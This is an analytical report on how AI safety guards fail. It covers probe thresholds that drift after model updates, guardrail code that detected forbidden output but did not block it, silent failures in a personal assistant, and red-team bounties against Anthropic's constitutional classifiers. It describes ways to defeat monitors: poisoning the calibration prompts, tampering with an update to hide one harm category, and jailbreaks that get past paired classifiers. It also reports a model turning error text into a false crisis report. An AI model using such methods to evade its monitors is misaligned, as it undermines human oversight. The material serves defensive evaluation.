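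Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts because they lie further out in the tail. If a threshold initially flags 5% of benign prompts, the same upward shift raises the rate to about 20%, a factor of four instead of six.

### The threshold after 16 real updates

Real updates shift different scores by different amounts, so the size of the problem has to be measured. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on harmful and benign prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor, kept the same probes and thresholds, and scored the same prompts again. This shows how each probe's operating point changed, which is its false alarm rate and detection rate at the threshold in use.

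In the study, a threshold "fails closed" (blocks too much) if the false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" (lets too much through) if the rate falls to half or less. The study covers 18 cases from 16 updates, in two phases.

Shire and Kim tested seven updates in the first phase, two of them on a second dataset as well, giving nine cases. Six of the updates turned a base model, which continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The seventh was a new version of a base model. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cases. The worst was an update of the Mistral 7B model, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service that receives a million benign prompts a day, this would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000 a day. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection of harmful prompts rose from 40% to 79% because their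 scores had increased too.

The second phase had nine cases, mostly updates from one instruction-following model to another. The threshold failed closed in two, failed open in one and stayed between those limits in six. It failed open when Mistral 7B Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false positive rate fell to about one eighteenth of what it had been, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Here too the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

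Across all 18 cases, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and none of the probes met Duan's criteria for being out of date.

The single case that failed open is the closest to a latent fault. When a guard starts missing more attacks, the only visible sign may be fewer alarms, whereas a guard that starts blocking 15% of ordinary requests draws complaints from users, and somebody investigates. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. At the rates from this case, the probe would flag about 10,070 prompts a day before the update and about 590 after it. An operator who counted alarms would notice the drop but might mistake it for an improvement.

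The two phases differed in more than the type of update, so they don't show that updating an assistant is safer for probes than an update that creates one. In the first phase, Shire and Kim chose the updates without a recorded rule and gave both models plain text. In the second, they used a rule to choose the updates before seeing any results, and gave the assistants text in their usual chat format. In three of the nine cases, this format changed along with the model.

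The outcome also depends on how the probe reads the activations. In the main results, which average over tokens, two of the nine cases with second-phase probes failed closed. When those probes read only the last position instead, none of the nine failed closed. Of the two that had, one failed open and the other stayed within the limits.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or examples of safe behaviour. The safety training disturbed the probes far more than the general training did. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training. Longer training did not make the damage worse. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies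 as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

All the models were open and had at most nine billion parameters. Shire and Kim assume that a developer replaces a model but keeps the probe and threshold, though they don't claim that any company does this. They chose a factor of two as the cut-off for failure after seeing the first scores, but the largest changes would count as failures under almost any cut-off.

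### Checks a developer can run after an update

AUROC can still show severe damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports losses much closer to Duan's than to Shire and Kim's.

In this 2026 paper, the AUROC of standard probes on a small Qwen model fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after fine-tuning. The loss was smaller when the probe's input was each prompt's similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts instead of its raw activations. Nobody has explained why Shire and Kim saw much smaller losses. Their models, data and training were all different, and they read each model at the layer where the probe had worked best. At other layers, the AUROC fell by up to 0.11. A large fall in AUROC is therefore a good reason to replace a probe, but a stable AUROC is little evidence that the threshold still works.

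A better check uses the benign prompts that originally set the threshold. The developer runs them through the updated model and compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after. If *T* is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the old mean and standard deviation, μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones, and *Z* a standard normal variable, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

*P*(*Z* ≥ (*T* − μ₁)/σ₁) / *P*(*Z* ≥ (*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)

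The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example with the upward shift, the ratio is 6.3. The false-positive rate also depends on the spread. If the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.25, the rate would rise from 1% to about 3.1%.

To compare the checks on more cases, Shire and Kim read the first-phase models at many layers, which gave 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved:

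| Check | Share of damaged cases flagged | Share of undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's limits | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Test for any change in the distribution of benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC check missed nearly all the damage. The test for any change in the scores found the most damage, but it also raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change in the middle of the distribution without affecting the few scores near the threshold.

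Even the direct count is sometimes wrong because it depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts and a threshold that flags 1% of them, about ten lie above the threshold. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the expected count is 20, but there is nearly an even chance of seeing fewer than 20. Storing more prompts reduces this problem.

The estimate assumes that the mean and standard deviation capture most of what an update does to the scores. Shire and Kim recorded their predictions and then tested this assumption on 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase. A model based on these two numbers matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73% for a model that used only the mean. The first model was less reliable where a developer most needs it, matching the change in 77% of the 22 combinations where the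 rate had moved noticeably.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can keep the probe and choose a new threshold. To do this, the developer runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model once and sets the threshold so that 1% of the new scores reach it. The prompts need no new labels because they are already known to be benign.

In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Duan recommends a different repair, a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones. This preserved the AUROC but often left the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map in 27 cases, the 18 described above and nine of their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13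 with the other. Duan reported that the repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but judged success by AUROC.

Resetting the threshold works only if the stored prompts resemble the traffic for which the developer chose the original 1% target. If users now send much longer prompts, for example, a threshold based on the stored ones may be wrong from the first day.

The stored prompts must also contain no harmful ones. A 1% threshold allows ten of 1,000 prompts to be flagged. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts fill all ten places, and the new threshold is higher than every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe detected only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cases, five such prompts were enough to reduce detection by ten percentage points.

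Recent user traffic can't reliably replace a stored set, because it contains an unknown share of attacks. Shire and Kim tried a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled traffic before and after the update. It worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of the traffic both before and after. When their share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold to keep the number of alarms constant, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

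### What benign prompts cannot show

Testing a guard on benign prompts measures how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it misses attacks. After the worst first-phase update, resetting the threshold returned the false-positive rate to 1%, but the probe then detected 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. On the second dataset, the false-positive rate was also on target, but detection fell from 71% to 63% after the same update.

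A loss confined to one kind of attack is even harder to notice. In the earlier example with normal distributions, suppose a tenth of harmful prompts concern one subject, and an update lowers the scores of only those prompts by two standard deviations. Detection on that subject falls from 75% to 9%. Benign scores do not change, so the estimated false-positive rate stays at exactly 1%. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961, less than half the 0.05 drop that would count as big.

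Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can cause such a loss on purpose. For one of three harm categories, three of five attempts got past both the AUROC check and the estimated false-positive rate. They detected the loss with canaries, sets of 47 to 99 known harmful prompts for each category, which they scored at the frozen threshold before and after the update. The canaries flagged every attacked model in which detection of the targeted category had fallen by at least ten points under both the old and the re-set threshold.

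Shire and Kim designed this check after they had seen the attack, and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. The canaries protect only the categories they include, and only while they remain secret. With 50 prompts and a detection rate of 75%, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a set that small can reveal a collapse to 9% but not reliably a fall to 70%. Stored attacks also do not show whether users have started to send new ones. A developer can learn that only by relabelling a sample of live traffic.

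## Detections that never reached the block

Shire and Kim's canaries tested whether a probe still scored known attacks above its threshold. But if the application doesn't act on a high score, it can still send out a forbidden text that the guard correctly recognised.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, had a fault of this kind. One of its guards compares a model's output with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text such as a 16-digit card number. The guard's detector reported a match with a forbidden pattern, but the toolkit allowed the output. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced the fault by running the last version before the repair.

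The fault lay in the step that turned a detector's result into a decision to allow or block the output. A small function called an output mapping normally did this. If a detector had no mapping, the toolkit applied a default, described in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, which blocked the output if the result was false or a number below 0.5 and allowed it otherwise. The regex detector had no mapping, and it returned a record with a field showing whether there was a match. Because a record is neither a true-or-false value nor a number, the default allowed the output even when there was a match. In the repaired version, documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, the detector has a mapping that blocks the output if there is a match.

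If the detector had returned a plain "true" for a match and "false" otherwise, the mistake would have been obvious from the first day, because the default would have blocked every clean output and made the application useless. Because the detector returned a record instead, clean outputs went through correctly, and the fault could show only when the model produced forbidden text and somebody noticed that it had not been blocked.

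### How a canary contract works

Liao calls the test that confirmed this fault a canary contract. It has five parts:

1. The tester takes two versions of the software, the one just before a public repair and the repaired one.
2. The tester looks for evidence that the guard should already have covered the case before the repair, for example in the documentation, an existing test or the developers' discussion. Otherwise a new feature could pass for a repair.
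3. The tester puts a harmless payload, the canary, only on the path that the repair changed. The payload might be an invented password or the name of a forbidden tool.
4. One check records whether the guard saw the payload.
5. Another check records whether the application then did what it should, such as blocking the output.

Liao counted a case as confirmed if the earlier version failed one of these checks and the repaired version passed it. In the regex case, the earlier version detected the payload but did not block it. Liao set aside candidates whose result depended on randomness in a model's output, because two runs could differ by chance.

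Where a tester puts the payload matters more than how sophisticated it is. Suppose an application accepts text in an old field called "messages" and a new one called "input", but the guard reads only "messages". If the tester puts an attack in both fields, the guard blocks the request and the test passes. The tester would find the gap only by leaving the attack out of "messages" and putting it in "input".

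Liao also tried weaker tests on five of the cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five despite the faults. Checking only that the guard had received the payload did not reveal the fault in NeMo or the one in Haystack, a framework that kept running past a configured stopping point.

### Four ways to lose a detection

Liao sorts the confirmed cases by the first broken link between the evidence and the decision. In five cases, which Liao calls carrier failures, the object the guard read no longer contained some information the guard needed. For example, Invariant, a tool that checks the actions of AI agents against a policy, matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. But the software had attached the "pending" label only to the message as a whole. Invariant acts on pending calls, so it discarded the violation.

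Another five were adapter failures, in which the guard produced a correct result but nothing turned it into an action. The NeMo regex fault is an adapter failure.

Four of the failures were authority failures, in which the software describes one event in two places and the guard relies on the wrong one. For example, a model's reply may contain a harmless sentence in its text field and a dangerous tool call in its structured data. A guard that checks only the sentence allows the reply, and the application carries out the tool call. Testing for this requires a case where the two descriptions disagree.

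The remaining four were surface failures. Developers had added a new kind of input or output, such as images or replies streamed piece by piece, but the guard still examined only the old kind. Sometimes the software assembled the new content after the check had run.

Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites, had a cruder fault that was not in Liao's sample. Its regex guard returned "pass" for every output without running the pattern. ajv009's fix, *Implement processOutput() in RegexpGuardrail*, makes the guard scan finished replies. The guard still skips streamed replies because the check runs before the complete text exists. Drupal's issue tracker also lists a related fault in which guards examined only the last message.

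### Eighteen repairs from eleven projects

Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 projects. Fourteen affected a point of enforcement, where the software should have blocked, changed or stopped something. In three, evidence failed to reach a program that evaluates safety or a prompt that contains safety instructions, and in the last, it was missing from a monitoring channel. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many language models, had four of the cases, each at a different place in its code.

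These counts do not measure a failure rate, because Liao started from public repairs. Every candidate therefore had a known fault, and undiscovered faults could not enter the sample. A failure rate would need a different denominator, such as the number of guarded paths in use, which nobody has counted. Liao hand-labelled 195 issue reports and pull requests (proposed code changes) found by searching for terms related to monitors and failures, and favoured cases that were feasible to reproduce.

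Liao examined 55 random merged pull requests and confirmed no cases among them. By the formula for failure-free reactor tests, the share of merged changes that are such repairs could still be as high as 5.3%, at 95% confidence. In a follow-up, Liao fixed the selection rule before screening 300 recent pull requests, of which developers had merged 186. Twenty-seven matched the search terms. One of these became a confirmed case, and three more were still awaiting reproduction. New repairs of this kind therefore turn up, but they are a small part of the work on these projects.

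The study also cannot show how long the applications were exposed. None of the 18 cases includes an earlier version in which the guard worked, so an update may have broken the guard, or the guard may never have worked. If it never worked, comparing a new version with the previous one won't reveal the failure, because both let the canary through. The test has to specify the correct result, for instance that the application must block the canary.

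### Making the software refuse to guess

NVIDIA later removed the cause of the regex fault from the whole toolkit. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, each built-in guard must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content, and the software no longer infers a decision from other kinds of result. Code that still supplies an output mapping stops with an error.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list similar changes in the same release, version 0.24.0. If a check on streamed output fails to run, one of the toolkit's engines now blocks the output. If the toolkit cannot interpret a safety model's answer, it now reports an error instead of recording a successful check. A service that runs checks on request now returns an error instead of a pass when it cannot run the checks the user asked for.

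These changes make several silent faults visible, but others remain. An application's own code still has to read the decision and stop, and a developer can forget to write that step. "Transform" decisions also have no effect on streamed replies, so a guard meant to remove card numbers leaves them in any reply that streams. NVIDIA documents this limit, but it is a latent fault for a developer who has not read about it.

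### An audit that knew only past failures

Repairing faults one at a time produces a growing collection of checks, each written after something went wrong. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined how well such a collection protects against the next failure. The system was Wu's personal assistant, which connects several language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac. Wu developed and operated it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. By June 2026 the assistant had 4,286 unit tests and a daily audit that ran 827 further checks.

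Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, error messages from a failed request got into the notes a model was summarising. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to the user in its routine digest.

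Wu checked whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It would not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the problem belonged to a category that no check had ever covered. Wu also found that the guards added after each incident would block a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases.

The study's selection rule makes the zero less surprising. An incident qualified only if all automated indicators had stayed normal, which excluded any failure the audit caught in time. Wu acknowledges this effect for the unit tests, and it also applies to the audit. The 12 incidents in unexamined categories are more informative, because more checks of the existing kinds would not have caught them.

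The figure of 13 is a judgement about future recurrences. Wu counted a recurrence as blocked if the new guards met the criterion at least halfway. Wu and Claude made these judgements without independent reviewers, and Claude had also helped write the guards, the incident reports and the paper. Wu discloses all this and has published the incident reports, so others can repeat the assessment.

In a more direct test that used deliberate damage, Wu replayed ten known incidents and tried six suspected weaknesses on the system's code. The guards caught all 16, but only after Wu added new guards in response to the suspected weaknesses. The final score is therefore little evidence of how the guards would handle a new scenario.

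Lessons were more effective when Wu applied them to all the code. Two days after Wu added a missing line to one script, an automated tool introduced the same error into eight others. Wu began writing scanners that search all the code for a known kind of mistake, and by the end of the study, none of the mistakes with a scanner had recurred. This is encouraging, but some of the scanners were only a few weeks old.

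### Sabotaging one's own checks

For every new check, Wu also requires somebody to introduce the fault it should catch, confirm that the check fires, and then reverse the change. One new check did not fire. The program that ran the checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran empty code, encountered no error and recorded a pass. This went on for months and affected about 8% of the 827 checks the system eventually had.

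Sabotage also exposed checks that could never fail, because they searched the code for a phrase that appeared in their own source. They had the same weakness as CrowdStrike's validator, whose long record of accepting files didn't show that it could reject a bad one.

The audit summary had a similar fault. It counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed, so it reported that everything was in order. In the longest incident, macOS had denied a scheduled backup job access to an external disk. It also denied access to the tools Wu was using to investigate. The tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as a normal result. Wu fixed this by recording "access denied" separately from "nothing found". NeMo's default had the same fault, because it allowed any result it could not interpret.

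Sabotage shows only that a check responds to the one fault the tester chose, on the day of the test. If someone renames a field the next month, the check can stop working again, so the tester has to repeat the sabotage, like any other proof test. A team can also apply the idea beyond software checks, for example by trying to get out of an environment to test its isolation.

A person discovered about 70% of Wu's silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for this, but warns that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Reading the output is also less useful for guards, because it can reveal a broken guard only after it has failed when needed.

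### A survey of public incidents

One assistant cannot show how common silent failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to estimate their frequency from public records. Bajaj calls a system evaluation-blind if it is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is incidental if a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has set it up, and structural if no available signal could reveal the failure. The NeMo fault was incidental by this definition, because the toolkit had the detector's match and only needed to compare it with what happened to the output.

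Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court records, regulators, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The 53% excludes another 14 composite incidents that Bajaj constructed.

The estimate is weak, partly because Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer checked 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but received only the definitions of the six failure classes, so the check covered the type of failure but not whether it was silent. Bajaj discloses that this engineer had also written a paper that the survey cites. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of evaluation, a class that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that class, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%.

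The sources also bias the figure, probably in both directions. Small faults that an alarm catches early seldom reach a court or a newspaper, and failures nobody has noticed cannot appear at all. At least one of the public sources concerns Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, which was conventional software, not AI. Even a random sample of 36 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 68%.

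The paper's abstract says that operational failures are always silent, but its tables describe evaluation failures that way and include no real operational incident. One bibliography entry pairs the identifier of Wu's paper with a different title and authors. The survey supports the claim that many published AI failures set off no alarm, but it cannot supply a rate for a risk calculation.

### What regression tests can find

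After every later change to the software, a regression test reruns a case that once failed. For the regex fault, the test is a single canary that produces a forbidden text and checks that the application blocks it. It takes seconds and would catch the fault if it came back. The test checks the final action, so it would also catch other breaks on the same path, such as a detector that no longer starts.

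A canary test can only cover a path that someone knows about. In eight of Liao's 18 cases, developers had connected a new kind of input or output without extending an existing policy to it, and a test written before that change could not have put a canary there. Developers can reduce the problem by listing every path through which text enters or leaves the application and releasing a version only if every listed path has a canary, though this still misses paths left off the list.

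Other checks follow from rules that correct software must always satisfy, so they do not depend on past incidents. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies this idea to the tools that AI agents call. Suppose an agent queries a database for the number of German orders that arrived late. The checking program, SilentGuard, also queries it for the number that did not arrive late and the total number of German orders. If the results are 300, 700 and 1,000, they are consistent. If the database ignores the condition about lateness, it returns 1,000 each time, and the first two counts do not add up to the third. However, if the database counts an order as late only when it is more than a week late, in both queries, the numbers still add up and the check misses the error.

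Developers could check guards in a similar way by comparing counts:

matches = blocks + recorded exceptions

outputs checked = outputs sent + outputs blocked

The first equation would have exposed the NeMo fault as soon as the detector matched something. A canary would have found the fault sooner, but the equation does not rely on anybody noticing the harmful text. The second equation can reveal a surface failure before any demand arrives, because ordinary replies on an unguarded route go out without a check. An authority failure satisfies both equations, because the guard checks every event but uses the wrong description of it. To find that fault, a tester still has to make the two descriptions disagree.

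## Hostile testing of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A canary tests a guard against a known attack. People who want dangerous information from a language model can keep inventing new attacks, so AI companies also ask outsiders to try to defeat their guards. This is called red teaming. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reported weaknesses. Anthropic has published results from several rounds of red teaming against its constitutional classifiers.

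### From written rules to a filter

The classifiers screen for requests that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's training teaches it to refuse them, but prompts called jailbreaks can get past that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. An amateur who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions and cannot check them. If each of ten questions independently has a 60% chance of a full answer, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because an attack that works on one question will probably work on the rest.

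The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes many prompts and replies for each category. Other programs translate them, rephrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new data. But if the rules leave out a danger, the training data and any test set generated from the same rules will probably leave it out too.

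The first design had an input classifier, which read the prompt, and an output classifier, which read the reply as the model produced it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate crossed a threshold.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the first bounty over two months through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Their task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using the hours testers reported, which may be too high.

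To grade the answers, a language model listed key points for each question from an unguarded model's replies. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded reply. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report passed on more than five.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The investigators traced it to the software around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault. NeMo Guardrails had a similar one, in which it correctly detected a problem but did not block it.

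The grading (the oracle, in the terms used for reactor tests) probably also counted some of the guard's successes as failures. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the scoring, and believe that many of these testers' high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

The prototype's main problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A filter that blocks this much will stop many attacks by accident, so the bounty was weak evidence about any usable version.

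### The public trial of February 2025

Anthropic then added many more permitted topics to the rules, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests with 10,000 generated attacks, the new classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

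From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the trial, reports that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the task, while all 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another had found a borderline universal one. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four $55,000 in total. The trial can't show whether they succeeded because of the prizes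 or the extra time.

An automated grader made the attack easier by telling participants immediately whether an answer passed. A real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them. But the grader also made the attack harder by refusing to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculates that 0.26% would have had a different outcome with a better grader.

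### Four designs under attack

Further testing found two classes of attack that could get past the paired classifiers. Both worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the reply, so neither could detect harm that was clear only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply alongside the prompt.

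This increased the extra compute by half, so their next design had two stages. A lightweight classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a better one. In the latest design, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations, which takes almost no compute to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues report a bounty round for each design, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, and as a universal jailbreak if it does so for all eight. They do not report how many people took part.

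| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal | Traffic refused | Extra computing (paired classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computation at roughly 1%, a large saving. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. But compared with the paired classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two designs in between had lower refusal rates than the final system. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. This figure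 counts every flagged query, including any real attacks, so the share of wrongful refusals may be lower.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last designs were equally weak per attempt, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable to the last about 15% of the time. The test conditions also changed. The designs guarded different Claude models, and for the last two designs Anthropic replaced half of the questions and raised the reward for universal jailbreaks.

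The latest design also has two weaknesses that a bounty may not reveal. If the probe scores an attack as harmless, the attack never reaches the second classifier, so the second classifier can't correct the mistake. And an update to Claude can shift the probe's scores, as Shire and Kim found with other models.

### What hours without a finding show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest design without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find them at a constant hourly rate, the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence. This bound is modest, because at that rate the 10,000 hours that the public spent on testing in one week of February 2025 would produce about 17 universal jailbreaks.

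Even that calculation is optimistic, because hours of attack are not independent. One tester may spend 100 hours on variations of a single idea, while another learns from each refusal and is far more likely to succeed in the last hour than in the first.

The single finding in 198,000 attempts is not a probability of failure on demand either, because the attempts do not follow an operational profile. Red-teamers choose each attempt in response to the last, and most are experiments. Once an attack works, they can repeat it, and the guard may fail nearly every time. If the attack then spreads online, the failure rate on real attacks can rise from near 0% to near 100% within a day, with no change in the guard.

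The outcome also depends on who does the testing, and a few hours of expert work can evidently reveal more than thousands of hours from a crowd. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It compares two systems, unnamed and released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other.

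Incentives also affect the result. The first bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and most participants earned little or nothing. Many skilled security researchers can earn more elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues point out that testers received their reward once an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

Getting past the classifiers also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. They worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

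### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose that team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team B has found 10 of A's 20, so it seems to find about half of the weaknesses that exist. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is 30. In general,

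total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different weaknesses, which leaves an estimated five unfound.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, some are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 110 weaknesses, of which 10 are so obvious that every team finds them and 100 are obscure. Team A finds the obvious ones and a tenth of the obscure ones, for a total of 20. Team B finds the obvious ones and a twentieth of the obscure ones, for a total of 15. On average, the teams have only half an obscure weakness in common, so the most likely overlap is just the 10 obvious ones. The results look the same as before and the formula again gives 30, but 85 weaknesses remain unfound instead of five.

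The large overlap came from the obvious weaknesses and made team B look more thorough than it was. The same problem arises when teams have read the same papers and try the same tricks. If one team tries only written attacks and the other only images, they will share few findings, and the estimate will instead be too high.

Anthropic's published results do not show which testers found the same weaknesses, so nobody can apply the formula to them. A bounty could collect this information, but the usual payment rules discourage duplicate reports. Anthropic's current programme pays for *novel* universal jailbreaks, so a tester who suspects that somebody else has already reported an attack has little reason to submit it. Paying a small sum for independent duplicates would help. The organisers would also have to decide when two prompts exploit the same weakness. If they merge reports too readily,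 they will overestimate the overlap and underestimate how many weaknesses remain. Planting known faults avoids the need for a second team, although planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Hostile tests as release evidence

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The institute also advises having third parties collect or review the evidence.

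*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how red teaming could fit into a release decision. For each tester, a hypothetical developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer adds time for obstacles that it tests separately, such as account bans, and compares the result with how long real attackers would persist. For example, if a novice would need 200 hours and only one in twenty novices would spend that long, the safeguards would deter the other 19.

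This expresses the result as the effort an attacker needs, which suits hostile testing better than a failure probability does. But the argument holds only if the testers are on average more competent than the novices they represent, have comparable resources and are well motivated. The test questions also have to resemble what real attackers would ask. A shared jailbreak would cut the time needed from 200 hours to minutes, so the hypothetical developer watches social media for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. It keeps testing after release and commits to act before the estimated risk exceeds a set limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a continuing bounty as one way to get enough warning.

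Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a bounty that gives accepted participants free access to the company's most advanced model, with the classifiers then in use, and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. An earlier round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested classifiers before their public deployment. The continuing programme covers only biological questions, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifiers handle chemical or nuclear ones. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish jailbreaks, even those Anthropic has fixed. This keeps attacks away from imitators but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

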